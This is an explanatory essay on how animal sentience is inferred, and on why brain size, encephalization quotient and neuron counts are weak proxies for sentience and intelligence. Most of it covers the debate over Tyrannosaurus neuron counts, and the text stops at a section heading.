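# Neuron counts, brain size and cognitive tests as evidence of animal sentience: their limits and the alternatives

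## What sentience is and why it has to be inferred

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as warmth, comfort, joy, pain, hunger, fear and boredom. Which animals are sentient matters in farming, fishing, laboratory research and law, because an animal that feels nothing cannot suffer from what people do to it. No instrument detects sentience, so researchers infer it from nervous systems and behaviour. Funders and lawmakers have often relied on cruder signs, such as brain size or how clever an animal seems.

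"Sentience" can also mean, more widely, the capacity for any subjective experience at all. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) distinguishes this from the capacity for experiences with valence, which is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. An animal could have the first capacity without the second. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets produced a contentless raw feeling, something like static on a television screen. A creature with only that feeling would have experience, but none of it would be pleasant or unpleasant. In animal ethics and animal welfare law, "sentience" mostly means the capacity for valenced experience, as when people ask whether a lobster suffers when boiled.

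Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses two imaginary drugs to show why valence is what matters morally. One turns the unpleasantness of pain into pleasure but leaves the patient as keyed up as before. The other makes the patient drowsy but leaves the pain just as unpleasant. The first would transform medicine, while the second would at best be a minor addition to other painkillers. Utilitarians, the neo-Kantian Christine Korsgaard and the justice theorist Martha Nussbaum all give valenced experience special moral importance, though for different reasons. Birch concedes that Kant himself would have rejected all three views.

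### Pain and the withdrawal reflex

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex, usually before the burn begins to hurt. Receptors in the skin detect heat that could damage tissue and trigger the protective movement. This detection of harmful stimuli by the nervous system is called nociception. Pain is the experience that follows. Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain has defined it as an unpleasant "sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is (as worded in *A systematic review of neurophysiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain*). In people, nociception and pain usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

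Nociception can occur in very simple systems. A paramecium, a single cell with no nervous system, backs away from acid and strong salt solution. A rat's spinal cord can still learn simple associations after being cut off from the brain. Even the more complex reactions of mammals may occur without feeling. When a rat is in danger, its heart rate rises and it freezes or flees. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, argues that the circuits behind these responses, which observers naturally attribute to fear, work in parallel with the circuits that produce the feeling of fear. On his account, the rat may well be afraid, but its freezing does not show that it is.

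Bad feelings can also occur without a detectable wound. Some people with sepsis describe a sense of impending doom that has no location in the body. Birch speculates that serious injury might feel something like this to a shark, since the little evidence available suggests that sharks have nociceptors (the receptors that detect harm) only in the head. Researchers looking for pain as humans know it could miss such a feeling.

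### Whether it feels, how strongly, and how clever it is

People often confuse three questions about an animal: whether it feels anything good or bad at all, how intensely it can feel, and how clever it is, meaning how well it learns, remembers, plans and solves problems.

Knowing that an animal can feel pain does not establish how intense its pain is. Someone could be sure that chickens feel pain without knowing whether a broken leg is worse for a chicken or for a dog. Intensity is hard to establish even in laboratory rodents, whose sentience few people doubt. A European directive classifies animal experiments as mild, moderate or severe, but Georgia Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, finds that it gives no evidence for the category it assigns to each procedure. There is no accepted standard of severity for checking these classifications. An indicator that rises and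 falls with an animal's distress can show that one cage is worse than another without showing whether either is bad.

Sentience is different from intelligence. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl pointed out that machines were already doing calculations and proofs and playing games, while he thought sentience plausibly required complex organic processes. Many people now doubt that sentience requires such processes, but the distinction still holds because the idea of feeling pain doesn't include being able to reason about it. Some minimum of intelligence may still turn out to be necessary for feeling, but this would have to be discovered empirically, and nobody has done so.

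### Why no one can calibrate the measure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. Proxies are common in science, and most are harmless because someone has checked them. To check whether grimacing tracks pain in adult patients, for example, a doctor can film their faces, ask each patient to rate the pain from 0 to 10, and compare the grimaces with the ratings. If the two disagree, the doctor trusts the patient's rating. Self-report is imperfect, but clinicians have treated it as the gold standard and validated every other measure of human pain against it.

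Sheep can't report their experiences in words. LeDoux argues that speech matters because people can respond to something they are conscious of either in words or by other means, but can respond to something they are not conscious of only by other means. Speech therefore distinguishes the two cases. All of a sheep's responses are nonverbal, the kind that can occur with or without consciousness.

*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a paper on fish pain, defines a report as an arbitrary, learned response, used flexibly, whose function is to inform an observer about an internal state. A yelp does not meet this definition because it is innate and would occur with nobody listening. The paper proposes testing whether animals can use their own internal states as cues, using a method from research on psychoactive drugs in which a subject learns to give one response in one state and a different response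 in another. Such a response would be closer to a report than a yelp is, but the animal might still merely register the state without feeling it.

The same difficulty arises when a test for consciousness is judged like a medical test, by its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly rules out). Calculating either figure requires subjects whose status is already known, and for consciousness those are, roughly, awake adult humans. *All animals are conscious in their own way* (Kaufmann, 2024) describes a proposal by Tim Bayne and colleagues to start from such agreed cases and extend the tests first to neighbouring populations and then to less familiar ones, revising them at each stage. This is sensible, but each extension relies on the assumption that what held for the last group holds for the next, and reaching octopuses would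 take many extensions.

Animal welfare scientists do have ways of checking their indicators. Mason lists five, and each rests on an assumption:

- Look for signs that accompany a feeling in people who report it. Researchers supported drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs this way. The assumption is that dogs and people share the relevant biology.
- Expose animals to something they avoid when given the choice, and see what else changes. This assumes that avoidance reflects a bad feeling.
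- Expose them to something that would have threatened their ancestors' survival or reproduction, such as the early loss of a mother. This assumes that evolution attached bad feelings to such threats.
- Give drugs that alter mood in humans. This assumes that the drugs alter feelings in the animal too.
- Compare the new indicator with accepted ones, as researchers did when they checked scales of facial grimacing against tooth-grinding, lameness and hunched postures. This assumes that the accepted ones were sound.

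Because the checks rest on different assumptions, an indicator that passes several of them deserves more trust than one that passes only one. This helps anyone comparing two ways of housing mice. But the checks mostly test which signs go with feelings in animals already assumed to have them, so they help much less with shrimp, where the dispute is over whether they have feelings at all. Mason accepts that no amount of such work fully solves the problem of other minds.

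Humans who cannot speak pose a milder version of the problem. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* recounts that critics objected to the pain association's 1979 definition because it did not fit infants or people with dementia. Infants, though, have human brains and later learn to talk. Other species don't, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, a survey of researchers, 36% of respondents said existing techniques can measure consciousness in animals, 49% said future techniques will, and 15% said neither can.

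### Markers

Without calibration, researchers can still collect markers, which are behavioural or neural features whose presence raises the probability of sentience. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, give the example of an injured dog that winces, limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where the injury happened and seeks out painkilling drugs. Together, these behaviours make it very likely that the dog is in pain, though they don't prove it.

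Birch compares markers to the symptoms of a disease, and argues that people who disagree about theory can still agree on a marker if it meets two conditions. It must raise the probability of sentience on at least one theory that deserves some credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim), and it must not lower that probability on any other. In an invented example, someone gives 20% credence to a theory on which tending a wound raises the probability that an animal is sentient from 10% to 50%, and 80% to theories on which it stays at 10%. Seeing the animal tend its wound should move this person from 10% to 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%), provided the observation does not also change their credence in the theories. The shift is small and depends heavily on the starting figures, which no experiment supplies. Several markers can add up to more, as in the scheme of eight criteria that British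 researchers later applied to crabs and octopuses.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews has objected, in Kaufmann's summary, that the method can only raise confidence, because scientists keep discovering new markers and so more and more species qualify. In principle, Birch's account answers this objection, because the confirmed absence of a marker should lower the probability of sentience. In practice, absence is hard to confirm. An animal may fail to tend a wound because it feels nothing, or because tending wouldn't help a body like its own.

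### Brains, and what the theories require

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. The cortex is the folded outer layer of a mammal's forebrain, and most of it is neocortex, a layered sheet found only in mammals. The corresponding upper part of the forebrain in birds and fish is called by the more general name pallium. The midbrain lies deeper, at the top of the brainstem, and all vertebrates have one. The cerebellum is at the back and base of the brain and helps control movement.

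The human cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, yet, as Birch points out, the cerebellum is not the seat of consciousness. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements, but their thinking can develop normally. What neurons do and how they connect evidently matters more for consciousness than how many there are.

A good theory of consciousness would tell researchers which structures or functions to look for in an animal. There are many theories and they disagree. Birch sorts the ones he thinks current evidence obliges people to take seriously into five positions:

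| What sentience requires | Which animals could have it |
|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms distinctive to primates, for example in part of the prefrontal cortex | Primates only |
| Mechanisms distinctive to the mammalian neocortex | Mammals only |
| The neocortex in mammals, or a different structure with an analogous function, such as the pallium of birds | Mammals, and other animals with such a structure |
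| Mechanisms below the cortex that centrally involve the midbrain | Vertebrates only |
| Those midbrain mechanisms, or a different structure with an analogous function, such as the central complex of an insect's brain | Vertebrates, and invertebrates with such a structure |

According to the positions in the first two rows, a trout feels nothing. According to those in the last two, it is sentient or at least a candidate for sentience, and the middle position leaves the question open. The claim that pain needs a cortex is therefore one position among several.

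More research on humans may not settle which theory of consciousness is right. Browning and Birch consider the global neuronal workspace theory, one of the most influential, on which information becomes conscious when a central mechanism broadcasts it to the systems for memory, planning, decision and report. Even if the theory is true of people, the human mechanism depends on the neocortex, so no bird or fish has exactly that mechanism, though some may have a different one that does similar work. The theory doesn't specify how similar a mechanism must be to make an animal conscious, and human data could hardly show this. Animal data could, but only to someone who already knew which animals were conscious. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* describes the same circularity in the case of fish. Knowing whether fish feel pain would help to decide between theories,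 but people hoped to find out whether fish feel pain by first deciding between theories. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about animal consciousness and that people should stop asking. Browning and Birch conclude that the field needs methods that depend less on any single theory, which seems the better response so long as decisions about animals have to be made anyway.

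### Two ways of being wrong

Anyone who makes such a decision can wrongly treat a sentient animal as unfeeling (a false negative) or an unfeeling animal as sentient (a false positive). A well-documented false negative involved a human patient, Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious and did not explain the tubes they put into her. When she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she reported that the suction through her mouth had been frightening and painful, and that she had tried to hold her breath to get away from it. Animals cannot later report what they felt, as she did, so this error leaves no record when it is made about an animal.

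Wrongly denying that an animal is sentient and wrongly assuming that it is rarely do equal harm. Browning and Birch give the example of decapod crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. By one estimate, farms raise at least 250 billion of them a year. If these animals are sentient and the law ignores them, practices such as live boiling cause suffering on an enormous scale, whereas protecting them when they are not sentient subjects some businesses to needless regulation. This comparison is a persuasive argument for protecting crustaceans because stunning an animal before boiling it costs relatively little. The balance is less obvious where precaution would mean giving up important medical research, and judging it requires decision rules as well as facts.

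Scientists have traditionally worried more about false positives than false negatives. In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Jeff Sebo (2026) argues that this preference partly explains the old habit of presuming that animals lack consciousness until someone shows otherwise, and that the best default for interpreting an experiment need not be the best default for running a farm. LeDoux, who is much more sceptical about animal minds, agrees that people should err on the side of caution in ethical decisions and that doing so is no reason to relax the standard of proof in the laboratory.

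### How intelligence became the stand-in

Many scientists and philosophers used to hold that consciousness depends on language, reason or self-awareness. If so, a test of intelligence would nearly be a test of consciousness. Early animal psychologists came to a similar view by different reasoning. They credited an animal with consciousness when it did things that people do consciously, and George Romanes, a follower of Darwin, called behaviour the ambassador of the mind. According to LeDoux, consciousness became the default explanation of complex behaviour until John Watson and the behaviourists excluded it from psychology for some decades.

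Cognitive tests are also convenient, because problem-solving and memory can be scored. In a typical task, an animal sees a sample, waits, and then has to pick out the match. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* reports that such tasks have given strong results in mammals and birds but patchy ones in reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. The tasks also require long training and may have little to do with how the animal lives, so a low score can reflect a badly chosen task. Clever animals can cope with more kinds of experiment, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how much they feel. Birch's extreme case is humans, whose feelings are the easiest to study because humans can describe them.

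Some mental abilities may nonetheless be better evidence than general intelligence. People find certain kinds of learning easier when they consciously perceive what they are learning about. One is trace conditioning, in which a puff of air hits the eye about a second after a tone. Browning and Birch propose looking for clusters of such abilities in animals. A single ability would be weak evidence, since honeybees manage a version of trace conditioning with smells and might do it unconsciously. A cluster would be stronger evidence, but mainly of conscious perception. Experimenters can stop a person from consciously seeing a picture by flashing another immediately after it, and a team has used this technique to separate two kinds of visual processing in monkeys. There is no equivalent technique for pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

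## Brain size, neuron counts and the dispute over Tyrannosaurus

Before anyone could count the neurons in a whole brain, researchers compared brains by weight. Weight alone favours big animals. A sperm whale's brain weighs almost 8 kg, about six times as much as a human's, but it also serves a far larger body. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison introduced a correction, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body mass. With both masses in grams, the formula for mammals is:

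EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The part in brackets is the expected brain mass. For a person who weighs 65 kg (65,000 g), 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives about 194 g. An actual brain of 1,350 g is about seven times that, so the person's EQ is about 7. The exponent of 2/3 has a geometrical rationale. If an animal gets bigger without changing shape, its surface area grows as the 2/3 power of its mass, and the brain's routine work of sensing and moving might grow with surface area. On this reasoning, any brain mass beyond the expected amount is available for thinking.

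Part of EQ's appeal is that it ranks humans first. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, which describes a version with an exponent of 3/4, lists 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen. But EQ can also rank monkeys above great apes, which researchers usually consider more intelligent. By Jerison's formula, a capuchin monkey with a 70 g brain and a 3 kg body has an EQ of 2.8, while a gorilla with a 500 g brain and a 120 kg body has an EQ of 1.7. An exponent of 3/4 would widen the capuchin's lead.

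EQ can also change when the brain doesn't. If the 65 kg person gains 25 kg, their EQ falls from 7 to 5.6. The formula applies only to mammals, because the expected brain size for a given body weight differs so much between groups. Jerison's formula predicts that a 1 kg mammal should have a brain of 12 g. The equations that Kai Caspar's team later fitted to living birds and reptiles give about 4 g for a typical 1 kg bird and less than 1 g for a 1 kg reptile. All three animals would have an EQ of 1 within their own group.

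Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared several brain measures with estimates of general cognitive ability in different groups of non-human primates. The estimates came from pooling many published experiments. Measures that corrected for body size, including EQ, predicted the estimates poorly. Absolute brain size predicted them best, and measures of the neocortex did no better than measures of the whole brain. This is strong evidence against EQ but weaker evidence for brain size, because later studies have repeatedly failed to reproduce the effect of brain size, according to *How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2024). In standardised tests, small-brained lemurs rival monkeys and great apes in several areas of cognition.

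All this work concerns intelligence, and nobody designed EQ to detect feeling. EQ ranks primates poorly by intelligence, so there is little reason to think it can rank animals by their capacity to suffer.

### Counting neurons

Brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons because some brains contain many more neurons per gram than others. Caspar's team gives the example of three animals whose brains each weigh about 0.37 g. The painted turtle has 14.3 million neurons, the short-tailed shrew 58.8 million, and the goldcrest, a tiny songbird, 164 million.

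Most such figures come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. It works by turning the brain into soup:

1. Researchers cut a preserved brain into regions, such as the cortex and the cerebellum, and weigh each piece.
2. They grind each piece in a detergent that dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
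3. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, bring the liquid to a known volume and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
4. They count the nuclei in at least four small samples under a microscope and multiply the average density by the total volume. Since each cell should have one nucleus, this gives the number of cells.
5. They treat another sample with an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and count the fraction of nuclei that carry it. Multiplying by this fraction gives the number of neurons.

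For example, if 50 millilitres of soup contain 2 million nuclei per millilitre, the piece of brain had 100 million cells. If 30% of the nuclei carry NeuN, 30 million of those cells were neurons.

The shaking matters because neurons are spread unevenly through the brain. The main older method, stereology, counts cells in a sample of thin slices and extrapolates, so a poor choice of slices gives a wrong total. The newer method assumes that no cells are lost during processing and that every cell has exactly one nucleus, according to *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, which applies it to fish. A few types of neuron also lack NeuN, although *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores, judges them too few to affect totals for major brain regions. The grinding also destroys every connection between the neurons, so the result contains no information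 about wiring.

Neuron counts now exist for animals from worms to elephants. John White and colleagues (1986) traced the whole nervous system of a nematode worm in electron microscope images, and Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped a fruit fly's brain similarly, with computer help. Witthöft (1967) counted a honeybee's neurons in tissue sections. Hinsch and Zupanc (2007) estimated the total number of cells in a zebrafish brain, which sets an upper limit on its number of neurons. The remaining figures come from the isotropic fractionator, which Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) used on birds, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009) on humans, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) on an African elephant.

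| Animal | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 302 in the whole body | White and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Honeybee | about 960,000 | Witthöft |
| Zebrafish | fewer than 10 million | Hinsch and Zupanc |
| Chicken (its wild form, the red junglefowl) | about 220 million | Olkowicz and colleagues |
| Raven | about 2.2 billion | Olkowicz and colleagues |
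| Human | about 86 billion, 80% of them in the cerebellum | Azevedo and colleagues |
| African elephant | about 257 billion, 97.5% of them in the cerebellum | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but only about 5.6 billion of them are in its cortex, compared with 16 billion in a human's. Researchers who use neuron counts to predict intelligence therefore usually count only neurons in the cortex or forebrain. There are good anatomical reasons for this, but humans ranked first only after the measure was adjusted in this way.

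### Three billion neurons in a Tyrannosaurus

Herculano-Houzel has argued for years that the number of neurons in the forebrain predicts an animal's cognitive abilities better than brain size does. She applied this idea to fossils in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023). Theropods are two-legged, mostly meat-eating dinosaurs, including *Tyrannosaurus* and birds. The telencephalon is the forebrain, made up of the pallium, the tissue beneath it and the structures that handle smell.

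Brains rarely fossilise, but the cavity that held one often survives, and a cast of this cavity, called an endocast, gives an upper limit on the brain's size. Herculano-Houzel plotted brain mass against body mass for 29 species of dinosaurs and pterosaurs. Most theropods fell near the line for living birds, and most other dinosaurs near the line for living reptiles. She took this as a sign that theropods were warm-blooded and had neurons packed as densely as those of birds such as chickens, pigeons and ostriches.

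For a *Tyrannosaurus* with a 343 g brain, this gave 3.3 billion neurons in the forebrain, about as many as a baboon has and more than any living bird. She credited the animal with baboon-like cognition and speculated that it might have made tools and had a culture. In an interview for Scientific American's *How Smart Were Dinosaurs?*, she said that *Tyrannosaurus* "had what it takes, in terms of number of neurons", to be as flexible as a macaw or a baboon.

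The inference goes from the skull to brain size, then to the number of neurons, and then to behaviour. Caspar, a biologist in Düsseldorf, and ten co-authors challenged all three steps.

Caspar and colleagues began with the size of the brain. The estimate of 343 g is based on the brain filling its cavity, as a bird's does. In crocodilians, membranes, fluid and large veins take up most of the space. The brain filled 31% of the cavity in one of the largest alligators measured and 42% in an adult female of typical size. Endocasts show that most dinosaurs outside the most bird-like theropods had a crocodilian arrangement. Applying these percentages to three adult *Tyrannosaurus* skulls gave brains of 97 to 174 g. That is about what one would expect of a reptile scaled up to 5 to 8 tonnes, and significantly less than for a bird scaled up to that size.

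They also found problems in the data. Some of the skulls came from juveniles. Two of the pterosaur names, *Rhamphorhynchus muensteri* and *R. gemmingi*, refer to the same species, yet Herculano-Houzel's method, which infers an animal's metabolism from its brain size, classified one as warm-blooded and the other as cold-blooded.

### Bird neurons or reptile neurons

Getting from the brain's size to a number of neurons requires a living model. Caspar's team fitted one equation to living birds, leaving out songbirds, parrots, birds of prey and their relatives, which have especially dense brains, and another to living reptiles. If M is the brain mass in grams, the equations are roughly:

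- bird: forebrain neurons = 42 million × M^0.717
- reptile: forebrain neurons = 12.3 million × M^0.655

For a 160 g brain, the first model gives 1.6 billion neurons and the second 340 million, a nearly fivefold difference. The dispute over how full the braincase was matters less, because assuming it was completely full instead of 42% full would raise the bird-based figure by a factor of about 1.9.

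| Brain of *Tyrannosaurus* | Forebrain neurons at bird density | Forebrain neurons at reptile density |
|---|---|---|
| 343 g (Herculano-Houzel, higher figure) | 3.3 billion | 450 million |
| 202 g (Herculano-Houzel, lower figure) | 2.2 billion | 320 million |
| 97–174 g (Caspar and colleagues) | 1.1–1.7 billion | 250–360 million |

A separate calculation, based on a digital model of the forebrain alone, gives 130 to 170 million neurons, assuming reptile neuron density. The highest of these estimates for Tyrannosaurus is about 25 times the lowest.

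Caspar and colleagues prefer the reptile densities because living reptiles and birds with relatively large brains tend to have more densely packed neurons, and the team estimates that *Tyrannosaurus* had a relatively small brain. Warm blood wouldn't justify using the bird densities, since mammals are also warm-blooded and, apart from monkeys and apes, pack their forebrain neurons only a little more densely than reptiles do. But the researchers concede that nobody can say when densely packed neurons evolved in the ancestors of birds, so either choice is defensible in principle.

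Their own method is also weak, because they read their estimates off regression lines. Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025) showed with simulations, in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, that this is an inaccurate way to predict a trait in a species that hasn't been measured. Predictions that also used the species' position on the family tree did two to three times better. These predictions come with a range of uncertainty that widens with the time since the species split from its measured relatives, which is very long for dinosaurs. Gardner and colleagues used dinosaur neuron counts as one of their four case studies, to illustrate uncertainty in both the data and the model.

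### What body size explains

Even with an exact neuron count, researchers would still have to infer behaviour from it. Giraffes have about 1.7 billion neurons in the forebrain, more than capuchins (1.1 billion) or any crow (0.4 to 1.2 billion) and as many as the macaques with the highest counts. Capuchins and some crows use tools. People know little about how giraffes think, but Caspar's team doubts that anyone would credit them with macaque-like cognition because of this number.

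One likely reason for the giraffe's high count is its size. The forebrain handles sensation and movement as well as thought, and a bigger body has more to sense and move. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Intelligent Was T. Rex?* quotes Cristian Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, a lead author with Caspar, contrasting a seven-tonne dinosaur with a 40 kg baboon.

In a second paper, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculated how much of the variation in forebrain neuron counts between species is associated with body mass. The share is 78 to 82% in mammals and about 90% among primates alone. In birds it is 60%, rising to 88% among parrots and songbirds. Humans have about as many forebrain neurons as predicted for a primate of their weight, and ravens about as many as predicted for a songbird of theirs. A high count in *Tyrannosaurus* would therefore be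 unremarkable, although nobody knows how neuron counts scaled with body mass in large dinosaurs.

These percentages come from logarithms of both quantities across species of very different sizes, so two mammals of equal weight can still differ several-fold. They also compare animals with their own relatives, and body mass can't explain why a songbird has far more forebrain neurons than a lizard of the same weight. A correlation also can't show what the extra neurons do. The team's best support for the idea that they serve the body comes from species whose sexes differ in size. Male southern elephant seals are much heavier than females, and their brains average 1,431 g, compared with 899 g in females. It seems more likely that the males need larger brains to run their bodies than that they are much more intelligent.

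### Evidence that neuron counts do matter

The best evidence for Herculano-Houzel's side comes from wild birds. Ornithologists publish reports when they see a bird feed in a way not previously recorded in its species. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) compared the tendency to make such innovations with neuron counts in 111 species, and found that species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more. The study used measured counts and accounted for the similarity between related species. Caspar's team, on the other side of the dispute, calls it the only study so far to do both, and accepts that neuron counts predict this behaviour. The study doesn't settle whether neuron counts or brain size is the better predictor, since Sol's team found that both absolute and relative measures of the brain are linked to innovation. Researchers also disagree about how well reports of new feeding habits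 measure innovation, let alone intelligence.

Breeding experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing species, because differences in anatomy and way of life can't easily explain results from a single species. Over several generations, researchers bred some guppies for large brains and others for small ones. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that the larger brains had more neurons, and tests on these lines have linked larger brains to better cognitive performance. But a similar comparison in laboratory mice found no such link. In humans, the number of neurons, which researchers have to estimate from brain scans, is moderately linked to intelligence, and the link differs between the sexes.

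Comparisons between distantly related groups give less support to the idea that the number of neurons sets the level of cognition. Crows have six to seventeen times as many neurons in the pallium as pigeons, and large monkeys and apes have two to six times as many as crows. If the idea were right, crows should do much better than pigeons on cognitive tests, and large monkeys and apes much better than crows. In a review that Caspar and colleagues cite, crows generally matched monkeys and apes, and pigeons did too in tests of number and short-term memory.

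Tool use also matches neuron counts poorly. It occurs in only 9 genera of birds and 20 of primates. Among crows, only the New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow make and use tools in the wild, though their relatives have similar brains. Both species live on remote islands, and their unusually straight beaks and the greater overlap between their eyes' fields of view help them handle sticks. Some ants also use tools, with a tiny fraction of the neurons that crows have.

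### Recounting a whale

In 2024 Caspar's team also cited stereological studies that put the number of cortical neurons at 37 billion in the pilot whale and 43 billion in the killer whale, two to three times the human figure. There was no sign that whales think better than people, so if those counts were right, the team argued, the number of cortical neurons could hardly determine intelligence.

The earlier estimate of 12.8 billion neurons in the minke whale's cortex, made with stereology, was probably too high. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the isotropic fractionator instead. They took the right half of the brain of one adult male killed by commercial whalers in Iceland, cut its cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each block and doubled the totals. The whole brain had 57.5 billion neurons,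 but 94% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had 3.2 billion, a quarter of the earlier estimate and a fifth of the human number.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the older studies sampled too few cells. The new count is close to what would be expected for a cortex of that size, based on the brains of the whale's hoofed relatives, such as pigs and antelopes, which makes it more credible. But it comes from half of one brain, and nobody has yet recounted the neurons of the pilot whale or the killer whale with the same method. Herculano-Houzel, a co-author, had a stake in the outcome because the old counts would have refuted her hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges.

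Caspar's team found the new result convincing enough to withdraw its argument from whales. That removes the most dramatic exception to the rule that more cortical neurons mean more intelligence, though the giraffe, the crow and the pigeon remain. The minke whale's 3.2 billion cortical neurons nearly equal the number that Herculano-Houzel had given *Tyrannosaurus*. On her view, this groups both animals with baboons, which illustrates how little we can infer about two animals' abilities from a similar neuron count.

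### Criticism of both sides

Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), a group based mostly at Lund University in Sweden, argue in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* that both sides oversimplified. They say the debate overlooked what cognition is for and underrated how hard it is to estimate neuron counts in extinct animals. They find Herculano-Houzel's view somewhat reductive, but they also reject the claim that neuron counts would reveal little about dinosaur cognition even if they were known. They regard the number of forebrain neurons as the best brain-based proxy available for cognition in mammals and birds.

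They rely partly on the endothermic brain hypothesis, which Mathias Osvath, one of the Lund group, had proposed with others in 2024. Warm-blooded animals burn far more energy than cold-blooded ones, so they have to find more food. According to the hypothesis, this need favoured larger and denser brains that can simulate an animal's surroundings and plan its search for food. If so, a warm-blooded *Tyrannosaurus* might have had mental abilities that no crocodile has.

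Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025. They accept that the hypothesis is sound in theory but find little support for it in fossils. Many extinct groups that seem to have been warm-blooded, including plesiosaurs, ichthyosaurs and the long-necked sauropods, show no sign of the enlarged forebrain that the hypothesis predicts. The ceratosaurs, a line of theropods, kept small, simple brains for roughly 150 million years despite apparently being warm-blooded. Some living cold-blooded fish also have very dense brains. Fossil evidence for warm blood is uncertain, so these findings count against the hypothesis but do not refute it.

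Jensen's team had cited 16 papers to show a close tie between forebrain neurons and cognition. Caspar's team makes the more damaging objection that none of these papers considers neuron counts directly. Most deal with the size of the brain or its parts. Forebrain neuron counts may be the best single proxy for cognition, but too few studies have tested this to be sure. Even the best proxy could be too unreliable to use on an animal that nobody can observe.

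The two teams agree on most of the important points about *Tyrannosaurus*. Neither team thinks present methods can recover how densely its neurons were packed or how much of the skull its brain filled, and both consider the resulting counts unfit for inferring its cognition. Darren Naish, a palaeontologist who co-wrote both of Caspar's papers, guesses in Tet Zoo's *The Continuing Debate on Dinosaur Cognition* that dinosaurs probably overlapped in cognition with turtles, lizards and crocodilians as well as with birds. Monitor lizards and other reptiles have done well in recent learning tests, and researchers still know little about the limits of their abilities, so he doesn't mean the comparison to belittle dinosaurs.

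### Speed, packing and wiring

Some researchers have tried to improve on simple neuron counts by adding other properties of the brain. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (2005) proposed that intelligence depends on the capacity to process information, which in turn depends on the number of cortical neurons and how fast signals travel between them. At the time, whales and elephants seemed to have nearly as many cortical neurons as humans, so the number alone couldn't explain human intelligence. Dicke and Roth (2015) developed the idea using the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and how fast their fibres conduct signals. Humans rank highest on this combined measure, followed by great apes and then monkeys. Whales and elephants rank much lower because their cortex is thin, its neurons are sparse, and its fibres conduct signals slowly.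 Crows and parrots have very small, closely packed neurons, which might explain their cognitive abilities despite their small brains.

This formula is more plausible than a bare count, since a signal that arrives late is less useful. But the minke whale result weakens part of the case for it. If whales have only a few billion cortical neurons, a simple count already places them below humans, so there is less need to appeal to slow fibres. A formula with four factors is also easier to fit to a ranking people already believe than a formula with one.

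The arrangement of neurons may also matter. Anton Reiner, a neurobiologist at the University of Tennessee, argued against Herculano-Houzel that a bird's forebrain doesn't scale up well. In a mammal's neocortex, neurons that work together sit in thin columns and communicate over less than a millimetre. In birds, and presumably in dinosaurs, the same work involves separate clusters of cells with longer connections, so a larger brain would be slower. Reiner concludes that crows and parrots are already near the limit for brains of this kind. The Italian neurobiologist Giorgio Vallortigara disagrees. He told Scientific American that fast communication is one of the strengths of bird brains and that they outperform mammals, including humans, in some tasks.

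Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis (2024) reviewed the relationship between cognition and brain size or neuron number. They found very noisy correlations between species, which weakened as more distant groups were included. A general law linking neurons to cognition should be easier to see across a wider range of animals. They argue that cognition depends on how networks are organised. In computer models, adding a layer or pathway or changing the pattern of connections alters what a network can do, each in a different way. Two brains with equal numbers of neurons can therefore have different abilities, and small insect brains can do more than expected from their neuron counts. Caspar and colleagues criticise how the review reconstructed many of its neuron numbers, but they reach a similar conclusion about distant groups.

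In animal welfare, the comparisons people most want to make, between chickens, fish, shrimp and bees, are between very distant groups. Neuron counts are weakest as a guide even to intelligence in such comparisons, but some people have used them to decide how much weight to give each animal's welfare.

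## Weighing a chicken against a human by neuron count

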